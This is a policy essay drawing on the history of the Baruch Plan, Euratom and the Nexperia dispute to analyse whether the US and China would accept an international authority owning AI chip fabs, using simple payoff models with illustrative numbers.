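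Atomic energy offers two precedents for an exclusive buyer. After 1946 the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on private companies to mine American uranium and was for years their only customer. Its guaranteed high prices set off a prospecting boom, so an authority that paid generously for accelerators might likewise encourage companies to build more plants. The other precedent is Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which has legally owned most of the fissile material in its members' civil nuclear industries since the late 1950s. Its supply agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear fuel, but power companies usually negotiate the terms before the agency signs. Euratom shows that companies can operate under such a rule for decades, though its members are friendly states with little reason to cheat each other.

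Forced sales can still require compensation. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it had made them hand over. An authority would face little risk from such a claim if it paid the market price for accelerators, but setting a low price would take part of the companies' property.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

A government can also take control of a chipmaker without buying any shares. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into nearly every car. The Chinese company Wingtech had owned it since 2019. The Dutch economy minister feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, so on 30 September 2025 he issued an order under a 1952 law that had never been used before. The order let him block decisions about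 Nexperia's assets, staff and know-how for up to a year. In early October, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of its output to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging. The Chinese unit told its employees to follow local managers and ignore instructions from the Netherlands. Nexperia then stopped sending wafers to the unit. Within weeks Honda had halted production at a car plant in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada. China began allowing exports again in November, and the minister suspended his order on the 19th. The court's measures stayed in place, and the two halves of the company continued their dispute into 2026.

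The Dutch government had secured the headquarters and the European fabs, but China could stop most deliveries because it controlled the packaging plant. TSMC and ASML could be split in the same way. TSMC has fabs in Arizona, Kumamoto and the Chinese city of Nanjing. ASML makes light sources in San Diego and owns only 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss company that makes its mirrors. Laws passed in Taipei and The Hague would not automatically transfer these foreign assets, so the other host governments would have to act at the same time.

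Zeiss went through such a split after the Second World War. American troops took dozens of its managers and scientists west from Jena in 1945, before the Soviet army arrived. East Germany's rulers nationalised the Jena works in 1948, but the people who had left rebuilt the company in West Germany. The two firms fought over the Zeiss name in courts around the world until they settled in 1971. The western firm now makes ASML's mirrors.

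## How the Baruch Plan was negotiated and defeated

Governments have to agree to create an international authority before they can hand plants over to it, and in the 1940s they never reached that agreement. UN members negotiated over the American plan for more than three years. Baruch's additions to the Acheson–Lilienthal report drew most of the attention at first, but they probably did not cause the plan's defeat.

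### What Baruch changed

Baruch weakened the board's demand for full international ownership by calling for "managerial control or ownership" in his speech, which Atomic Archive reproduces. The change mainly affected mining. According to Wu, his delegation would have left the mines in national hands under the Authority's supervision, but given the Authority absolute ownership of the uranium and thorium they produced. Baruch also relied more on inspection than the board had, and insisted that the Authority's staff be free to enter and leave every country.

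His larger additions concerned punishment, which the board had left out of its report. Baruch called for "immediate, swift and sure punishment" of violators, as Evatt reported. He suggested that the United Nations could also hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing with Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. His delegation listed the main offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
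- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed
- deliberately interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one

The Security Council would decide how to respond. None of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could use a veto to protect a violator. The delegation also suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some preparations for atomic war, so that states could lawfully defend themselves earlier.

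Baruch wanted punishment to be swift because he expected the board's plan to give only three months to a year of warning. That left little time for debate in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union was already using its veto often. He also had personal reasons for changing the plan. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a report others had written. He had hoped to propose disarmament covering all weapons, but Byrnes refused, and Wu suggests the stricter atomic plan partly made up for this.

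When they met Baruch's team in May, Acheson, Lilienthal, Oppenheimer and their colleagues unanimously opposed the penalties as unworkable in the political conditions of 1946, and argued that absolute security was impossible. Baruch also consulted three military chiefs. Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while Carl Spaatz supported them. Truman approved both the penalties and the removal of the veto.

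Acheson also considered the veto irrelevant, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in their study of the Baruch Plan, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). If a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they chose, even by going to war, and a veto could only deny them the Security Council's approval. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same argument publicly that September.

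Removing the veto was still a lot to ask, because Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to accept a rule for atomic weapons that the United States rejected for wars in general. The American government had insisted on a veto when it helped write the UN Charter in 1945, because it would not let other countries order its forces into action. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that all the great powers still felt this way.

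### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative on the Security Council, replied on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed that states first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would work out how to ensure that states complied. The Security Council would keep its veto. The American ambassador in Moscow summarised the proposal for Washington as a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks (Smith 1946).

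Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so at first only it would have had to give anything up. Acheson's committee, like the board, had already dismissed this kind of agreement in its letter introducing the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The historian Joseph Nogee, quoted by Wu, thought Gromyko's proposals too vague to count as a plan. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

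American actions that summer probably added to Soviet doubts. On 1 and 25 July the armed forces exploded atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effect on warships. The Atomic Energy Act of 1 August banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. But the act let a future treaty override any part that conflicted with it. Foreign governments could read the law either as an attempt to keep the American monopoly or as preparation for giving it up.

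In July Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The UN Atomic Energy Commission then waited for its scientific committee, which reported on 2 October that it had found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. The Soviet member called this conclusion hypothetical because the available information, most of it American, was incomplete. The committee had deliberately not considered whether control was politically feasible, the question that divided the governments.

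Relations worsened during the autumn. Truman dismissed Wallace in September for publicly urging more cooperation with the Soviet Union. In October Molotov attacked Baruch personally in the General Assembly and called for general disarmament, which Byrnes had kept out of the American plan.

### From the first vote to the Soviet bomb

The commission consisted of the eleven members of the Security Council and Canada. Baruch pressed for a vote before its membership changed in January. The table shows the main votes on the plan.

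| Date | Body | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1946 | UN Atomic Energy Commission | First report, based largely on the American plan | 10 in favour; the Soviet Union and Poland abstained |
| September 1947 | UN Atomic Energy Commission | Second report, with detailed controls | 10 in favour; the Soviet Union opposed it and Poland abstained |
| June 1948 | Security Council | Approval of the commission's reports | Soviet veto |
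| November 1948 | General Assembly | Approval of the majority's plan | 40 in favour, 6 against, 4 abstentions |

The first vote took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, though Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place it in the Security Council. No country had a veto in the commission, so the majority could adopt its report without Soviet consent, but it still needed that consent to create a worldwide authority.

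Baruch and his staff resigned after the vote. The Security Council could not agree on the report and returned the matter to the commission in March 1947. That year the Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments to the report. Under one of them, the international body would have decided inspection matters by majority vote "in appropriate cases".

Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department, later saw this as a missed opportunity. By asking which cases were appropriate, the Americans could have moved the argument from the veto to the powers of the control body, a much less sensitive subject. Baruch had already resigned, so the responsibility lies with the officials who kept to his position, although Wu blames Baruch for insisting on his original proposal.

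The majority spent much of 1947 working out what the authority would own, license and inspect. It also decided that the treaty, rather than the authority, should set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles among countries, because their distribution affected world security. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and the conflict between India and Pakistan, never took up the second report.

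In April 1948 the commission rejected the Soviet proposals, saying they "ignore existing technical knowledge". The next month it reported that the talks had reached an impasse and asked to suspend them. After the Soviet veto in June, the General Assembly approved the majority's plan in a non-binding resolution and insisted that the talks continue. Some American officials had wanted to withdraw earlier, but allied governments had discouraged them.

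The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. (Wu gives 23 September, the day Truman announced the test.) The American plan had assumed that one country would hand over its bombs while the others agreed never to make any, but now two countries had the bomb. In November the General Assembly agreed to suspend the commission's work.

### How firm American support was

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost any hope of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda. If they are right, officials gave up on the plan at about the time Baruch presented it.

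American support for international control had never been uniform. The Board of Consultants believed that its plan could work. Truman was interested enough to have a proposal put to the United Nations, but he lost interest as he came to see Soviet foreign policy as aggressive. Historians now think that Baruch was at best weakly committed to international control. Some officials valued the talks because the public wanted them and because the Soviet Union could take the blame if they failed. This gave these officials little reason to make concessions, though it does not prove that they wanted the talks to fail.

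The American monopoly was another reason to hold out. The United States had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, so many officials saw the bomb as a substitute for troops in Europe. They also expected the monopoly to last. General Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant had estimated in September 1944 that another country could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union did so in just under five. If Groves had been right, the United States could have waited years for a better offer, but by Bush and Conant's estimate the monopoly had only about two years left when Baruch spoke.

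Few people could challenge Groves's estimate, because he based it partly on a secret American and British effort to buy up the world's uranium. He claimed in December 1945 that this effort controlled 97 per cent of uranium output. The United States also kept secret how few bombs it had. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed that 196 were available, when the real number was about seven. Truman himself was shocked in 1947 to learn how small the stockpile was.

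Domestic politics narrowed the American position further. A treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which then had 96 members, so 33 senators could block it. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress trusted him, and Baruch promised senators in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spying made the public more suspicious of sharing information. The atomic scientists, who were among the strongest supporters of international control, spent much of that year campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy at home.

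Baruch had presented his proposals as a basis for discussion, but he treated them as close to final. He and his advisers believed they had offered as much as the United States safely could, and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. He had also stressed the need to remove the veto so often in public that he could hardly compromise on it. Wu sees a broader failure among the Americans, who from the beginning thought more about whether a system would be effective than about whether the Soviet Union would accept it.

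These pressures explain why the United States offered so little, but they don't show that a better offer would have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

### Would the original report have fared better?

The best argument that Baruch's penalties hurt the plan's chances is that they gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. Gromyko's only direct response to the American plan in his June speech was to defend the veto. Bechhoefer thought the dispute let the Soviet government oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", without having to discuss how control would work. Without the penalties, Gromyko would have had to explain much sooner what kind of control his government could accept.

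American negotiators would also have had more room to compromise if the government had presented the Acheson–Lilienthal plan instead of Baruch's. The board had called its report "a place to begin", and it wanted less inspection than Baruch did. Members of the board and of Acheson's committee declined to work under Baruch, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise him, and they would not have had that reason to decline if the plan had been their own.

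The best argument against blaming Baruch's changes for the defeat is that the original Acheson–Lilienthal report required even more international ownership, which the Soviet Union also opposed. Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko called such ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let an international body interfere in a country's internal affairs. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's first report proposed less international ownership than the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and the Soviet Union still rejected it. The Acheson–Lilienthal report would also have let the United States keep making bombs during the early stages of the plan.

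The Soviet government already had its own bomb programme. Stalin had been fully committed to it since August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Even if Stalin had agreed to a treaty with no penalties, the Senate might have refused to ratify it.

The case against is stronger, because the Soviet position hardly moved when the majority softened its position on mines. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking would probably not have been enough either, and that an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position in the world. Talks based on the original report might still have been more useful, even if they failed, because the two governments would have spent less time on the veto and more on ownership and inspection, where they might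 have found a smaller agreement.

### A veto above a chip authority

A chip authority that relied on the Security Council to punish violators would face the same dispute. The United States and China, whose cooperation it would need most, are both permanent members. Either could veto a resolution against itself or against a friendly country that had seized a fab. The council has imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes, but never on a permanent member. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the experts who monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

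Even without the veto, other countries would still have to be willing to punish a great power. In 1949 the American military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would have to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. The United States never issued one, although for most of that year it was the only country with atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute its restraint partly to a public tired of war.

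A threat deters a violator only if others are likely to carry it out:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance that others act × harm to the violator

Suppose members detect 90 per cent of violations. If there is a 5 per cent chance that they respond to a detected violation by going to war, and war would do the violator 100 units of harm, the expected penalty for a violation is 4.5 units. If there is an 80 per cent chance that they respond by stopping chip supplies, which would do 10 units of harm, the expected penalty is 7.2 units. These numbers are invented, but they show how a mild penalty can deter more than a severe one that is unlikely to be imposed.

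The authority could impose some mild penalties without the Security Council. It could stop delivering accelerators, servicing machines or renewing the licences on leased chips. The Soviet amendment of 1947 suggests that even a country determined to keep its veto might let such a body take some decisions by majority vote. But these penalties would work best against customers. A country that seized a complete supply chain on its own soil would depend much less on deliveries, so the other members would need stronger sanctions.

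Negotiators could also have the penalty take effect unless members voted to stop it. The Security Council did this in 2015, when it endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions, but they refused to recognise them, so the rule did not secure their help with enforcement.

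For chips, the equivalent would be a delivery permit that expired unless the members renewed it. If renewal required unanimity, any member could stop supplies to a violator, but it could also cut off a rival that had done nothing wrong. If renewal required only a majority, no single member could block supplies, but a violator with enough allies could keep receiving chips.

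## Why a country that is behind would refuse

Apart from the veto, the American and Soviet governments disagreed about who should make the first concession. The United States wanted an international authority working inside the Soviet Union before giving up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it let foreigners in. Goldschmidt, in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986), traces the failure of the talks to this dispute and to the one over what kind of body should be in control. He had watched both disputes as scientific adviser to the French delegation.

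### The staged transition

The letter introducing the Acheson–Lilienthal report (Barnard et al.) lists four points at which the United States would release information. During negotiations, the United States would tell other governments enough to judge whether the plan could work. Once governments had founded the Atomic Development Authority, the Authority would receive most of the remaining science. It would receive the practical know-how when it was ready to run production plants. It would learn how to build a bomb only at the very end, when it took over research on explosives.

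Mines would change hands first, before plants and weapons. The board's chapter on the transition, which Atomic Archive reproduces, says that control of raw materials had to come first. It suggests that the Authority might have to certify that it controlled the world's uranium before it moved on to other tasks. In the meantime, the Authority might keep accounts of what Oak Ridge and Hanford produced, but the United States could go on running them.

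The board left the rest of the timetable to negotiation. It thought the timing could decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. The letter was more explicit about bombs, stating that neither the proposal nor the founding of the Authority would oblige the United States to stop making them. The United States would have to stop at some stage, but the letter gave no date and left the decision to the American government.

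The letter also estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a rival that already had the industry, scientists and uranium to build a bomb within five years, but would help a slower programme very little. Theory could save time by ruling out methods that did not work and letting engineers start several tasks at once. The board checked the items it wanted to release against a secret list by Manhattan Project scientists. All of them were already public or were things the scientists wanted to declassify eventually.

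Much of the chapter was meant to reassure Americans. If the plan collapsed halfway, the bombs and most of the plants would still be in the United States, which would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". A Soviet official reading the same passage would have seen that the plan left the Soviet Union at a disadvantage.

### How it looked from Moscow

Starting with raw materials would have hurt the Soviet project most, because it lacked uranium. In 1945 Soviet scientists searched defeated Germany and found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds. Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientific work, reportedly said that this saved about a year, which is as much time as the first American disclosures could save, according to the letter. The uranium went into the first Soviet reactor, which started in the last week of December 1946, days before the UN Atomic Energy Commission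 voted on the American plan. An authority that took over the world's uranium would have stopped such a project near its beginning, while Hanford continued to make plutonium.

The survey for uranium was also a military risk. Goldschmidt explains that the Soviet Union relied on keeping the locations of its military and industrial sites secret to protect against an American atomic attack. Foreign geologists and inspectors would have found many of those sites while only the United States had atomic bombs.

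In return, the Soviet Union would have received information, some of which it already had. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by mid-1945. The letter's estimate of a year was therefore probably too high for the Soviet Union. American engineers would also have kept what they had learned by building bombs, so if the agreement had broken down after both countries stopped, the United States could have started again much faster than the Soviet Union.

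Soviet diplomats complained most openly about who would control the Authority. Gromyko told the Security Council in 1947 that the Authority's majority might take one-sided decisions and that the Soviet Union could not count on its goodwill, according to a contemporary newspaper report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. His fear was reasonable, since only Poland had sided with the Soviet Union in the commission. Under the commission majority's plan, the Authority would have set quotas for mining and energy production in every country. A Soviet directive of November 1948, listed in the University of Maryland collection, took the position that quotas were useless unless governments also banned atomic weapons.

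### Would Stalin have accepted any version?

The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) uses cables from Stalin's files to show that the Soviet government could change its position when it looked bad. On 12 October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, who ran the bomb project, complaining that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose any verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November Molotov proposed that the Soviet disarmament plan add permanent control and special inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed within two days.

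The result was the inspection plan that Gromyko presented on 11 June 1947. States would keep their own mines and plants. An International Control Commission would visit them periodically, check their stocks and accounts, and carry out special investigations if it suspected a violation. It could do its own research on peaceful uses but not on weapons. Gromyko's delegation ruled out continuous inspection, arguing that it would amount to management. It also insisted that the ban on atomic weapons take effect before governments concluded the agreement on inspection.

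Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris the next day that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He nevertheless helped write the majority's 1948 statement rejecting the Soviet plan. The statement called it "completely unrealistic" to expect a country to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that all others would be prevented from making them. By 1986, as he noted with some regret, 127 countries had done roughly that by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet plan was stricter than the treaty in one respect, because it covered uranium mines.

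It is uncertain whether the Soviet offer was serious, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have published relatively little on the Soviet side. Goldschmidt suspects that the Soviet leaders may have made the offer because they were sure the West would refuse. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deprive the United States of any political benefit from its monopoly, which required a reasonable-looking alternative whether or not he hoped for a treaty. Gromyko later said that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

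Stalin would probably have refused any agreement that ended his bomb project before he had a bomb. He might have accepted periodic inspection of some national plants, especially after a successful test. In the 1950s, when it had its own weapons, the Soviet Union helped found the IAEA, partly to keep the United States from dominating peaceful atomic energy. It then supported India and other developing countries when they objected to the agency's safeguards.

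### The choice as an inequality

A lagging country should join an authority only if its share is worth more than what it can expect from continuing alone:

S > p × V − C

S is the value of its share in the authority, p its chance of catching up, V the value of having the capability independently and C the cost of racing. The share is itself a gamble, because the authority may fail after the country has given up its own programme:

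S = q × W + (1 − q) × L

Here q is the country's estimate of the chance that the authority works as promised. W is what the share is worth if it does, and L is what the country is left with if it does not.

Suppose that Stalin valued an independent bomb at 100 points and gave his scientists a 90 per cent chance of building one. After subtracting 20 points for the effort, refusing was worth 70. If a share in a perfectly functioning authority was worth 60, he would have refused even if he had trusted the Americans completely. The two halves of Gromyko's remark correspond to different parts of the formula. If Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, V was too high for any offer to succeed. Better guarantees might have helped if he refused because he expected Truman to keep American bombs, since the problem was then a low q.

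The table applies the formula, again with invented numbers, to a country that is behind in chips. The country gives itself a 60 per cent chance of catching up, and the burden of racing counts as −15, so refusing is worth 45. A share in a working authority is worth 60. If the authority collapses, the country has lost years of its own development, which counts as −20.

| Offer | q | L | Value of joining | Value of refusing | Decision |
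|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged transition, leader gives up its advantages last | 40% | −20 | 12 | 45 | Refuse |
| The same, with a guarantee that covers losses in a collapse | 40% | 0 | 24 | 45 | Refuse |
| Early transfer of a working fab to its soil | 40% | 40 | 48 | 45 | Join |
| Staged transition, but the country fears an AI disaster | 40% | −20 | −12 | 5 | Refuse |
| The same fear, with more trust in the authority | 70% | −20 | 24 | 5 | Join |

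In the last two rows, the country thinks that a race carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which it would lose 400 points, which lowers the value of racing by another 40. Fear alone doesn't change its decision, because it expects that the authority would probably fail and the race would then resume. More trust in the authority without the fear wouldn't be enough either, since joining would then be worth 36. The country joins only when it both fears the race and believes that the authority would stop it.

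The country's decision also depends on how confident it is in its own engineers. With these numbers, it would accept the staged transition if it thought its chance of catching up was below 27 per cent.

A country behind in AI may need to catch up more fully than a country behind in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas nobody can yet see such a plateau for AI. The Soviet Union could deter the United States even with far fewer bombs. A country with a twentieth of its rival's computing power may have no comparable safety, so it would have to keep pace for years. This lowers its chance of success but raises the value it puts on trying.

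### China's self-reliance

China is acting like a government that expects to catch up. Its main state chip fund has raised money three times since 2014, most recently 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024. This spending on the race is small relative to China's economy. It equals about a quarter of one per cent of one year's output, and the fund will spend it over many years. In its October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies.

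The Chinese government has even discouraged companies from buying American accelerators that the United States was willing to sell. In July 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers became "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials reportedly found this insulting, and over the following weeks they urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to comply with export rules. In September they told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese AI chips.

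Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its much stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Chinese customs officers at first blocked the chips, according to press reports in January 2026, but the Chinese government then let a few large companies buy some.

China had good reason to want those chips because its own producers could not make enough. By restricting them, it accepts less computing power now in order to give Huawei and SMIC customers. A government that makes this choice probably places little value on a share in a foreign-dominated authority, at least as long as others could cut off deliveries. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of the restrictions may have been bargaining tactics, and a chip that China partly controlled would be a different offer from one that only Nvidia and Washington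 controlled.

China's statements on AI governance leave more room for agreement. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes technological monopolies and the disruption of supply chains. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. These complaints are aimed at American export controls, but they would apply equally to an authority that closed Chinese fabs and left the rest under American influence.

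Chinese leaders have also spoken of AI's dangers. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures to a car's brakes, saying that nobody can accelerate with confidence without them. His remark suggests that China would like other countries to adopt safety measures too, but it is little evidence that China would hand over its fabs to achieve that.

### The dialogue of September 2026

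After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The governments planned another exchange by November.

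American and Chinese officials had already held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new arrangement goes further by giving the two sides a way to tell each other about accidents. It could raise q in the inequality, because a government that reports its own failures honestly becomes easier to trust. Reports of dangerous behaviour by AI systems could also make both governments more afraid of a race. But neither the channel nor the dialogue transfers a plant or limits the number of chips, so they do little to improve the position of a country that gives up its programme if the other side then fails to keep the agreement.

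### Why the leader might refuse too

The United States would also have to give up its lead in AI and its power to decide how much to share, and it means to keep both. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is subtitled "Winning the Race", and in it Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Two months later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The government has since been willing to sell China some accelerators, but it has also restricted remote access to American chips, and congressional leaders have backed the Chip Security Act.

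Suppose the United States values keeping its lead at 100, China catching up at 40 and joining the authority at 55, and that racing reduces either of the first two payoffs by 10. If p is again China's chance of catching up, racing is worth 90 − 60p to the United States. It should therefore join only if it thinks China's chance is above 58 per cent. China would accept the staged transition only if it thought its chance was below 27 per cent. If both governments had the same estimate, at least one of them would refuse.

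Offering China a fab would raise its limit to 63 per cent, so both countries would join if they put China's chance between 58 and 63 per cent. But the United States would lose something by helping to build the fab. If this reduced its value of joining from 55 to 50, it would join only if it put China's chance above 67 per cent, and there would again be no range in which both would join. A concession that merely moves value from the leader to the follower may therefore bring them no closer to agreement.

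Shared fear has a different effect, because both countries gain from avoiding a disaster. If both feared a race as much as the frightened country in the table, and both thought the authority had a 70 per cent chance of working, the United States would join above 12 per cent and China below 79 per cent.

The governments could also agree if each was pessimistic about its own prospects. In 1946 both were optimistic, since Groves expected a long American monopoly and Stalin was putting enormous resources into ending it. American officials who believe that export controls will hold China back for a decade would repeat this mistake, and so would Chinese officials who believe that self-reliance will soon succeed.

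The board's argument that the leader's monopoly would end anyway is weak for chips as long as Nvidia's output grows as fast as Huawei's. A Chinese breakthrough in lithography would strengthen the argument, but it would also leave China with less reason to join.

### What might win over a country that is behind

Taking steps at the same time would most directly address the quarrel of the 1940s. In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union offered to let the ban on atomic weapons and the inspection agreement come into force together, but the majority still refused. The concessions would have been unequal, because a ban can take effect in a day, while an inspectorate needs years to recruit staff and find the plants. The United States had so few bombs in 1946 that, as Goldschmidt points out, it could hardly have hidden a significant number. Destroying a few bombs for each group of Soviet plants opened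 to inspectors might have been a fairer exchange, and one that both sides could check.

For chips, the United States could relax an export restriction each time China placed a group of fabs under the authority. If each side's concessions were worth 50 points, a single exchange would put all 50 at risk, but ten equal steps would risk only 5 at a time. Trading in steps works for chips and spare parts, which a government can deliver in batches, but works badly for know-how, which nobody can take back, and for China's EUV project, whose engineers would soon disperse if the government stopped it.

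A fab on Chinese soil changes the decision in the table because it would leave China better off if the agreement collapsed. It would have to be built before China closed its own plants, since a promise to build it afterwards would have the same fault as the American timetable of 1946. However, a black-box fab that foreign engineers could abandon would be worth much less than 40 points to China, and one that Chinese engineers could run alone would be the hardest for the United States to accept.

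A share of the output would be easier to deliver. By Epoch AI's forecasts for 2026, one fifth of Nvidia's output would give China 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about five times Huawei's entire production. But Iran's experience with Eurodif would make any government cautious about relying on future deliveries. Chips leased with expiring licences would stop working if the agreement failed, even those already in China, unless China could break the locks. The authority could sell part of China's share outright, but it would then lose control over those chips.

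The authority could also let China keep its own fabs running under inspection. If China could leave and resume the race without any loss, a collapse would leave it with the same 45 points as refusing at the start, and the value of joining would be:

60q + 45(1 − q) = 45 + 15q

This is more than 45 no matter how little China trusts the authority, as long as it sees some chance of success. It would not have persuaded Stalin on the earlier numbers, because he valued his own bomb more than even a perfect authority. It might persuade a country that mainly wants computing power and fears being cut off. But national plants under international inspection are much closer to Gromyko's 1947 proposal than to the board's, and the United States would have to supply chips to a rival that was still learning to make its own.
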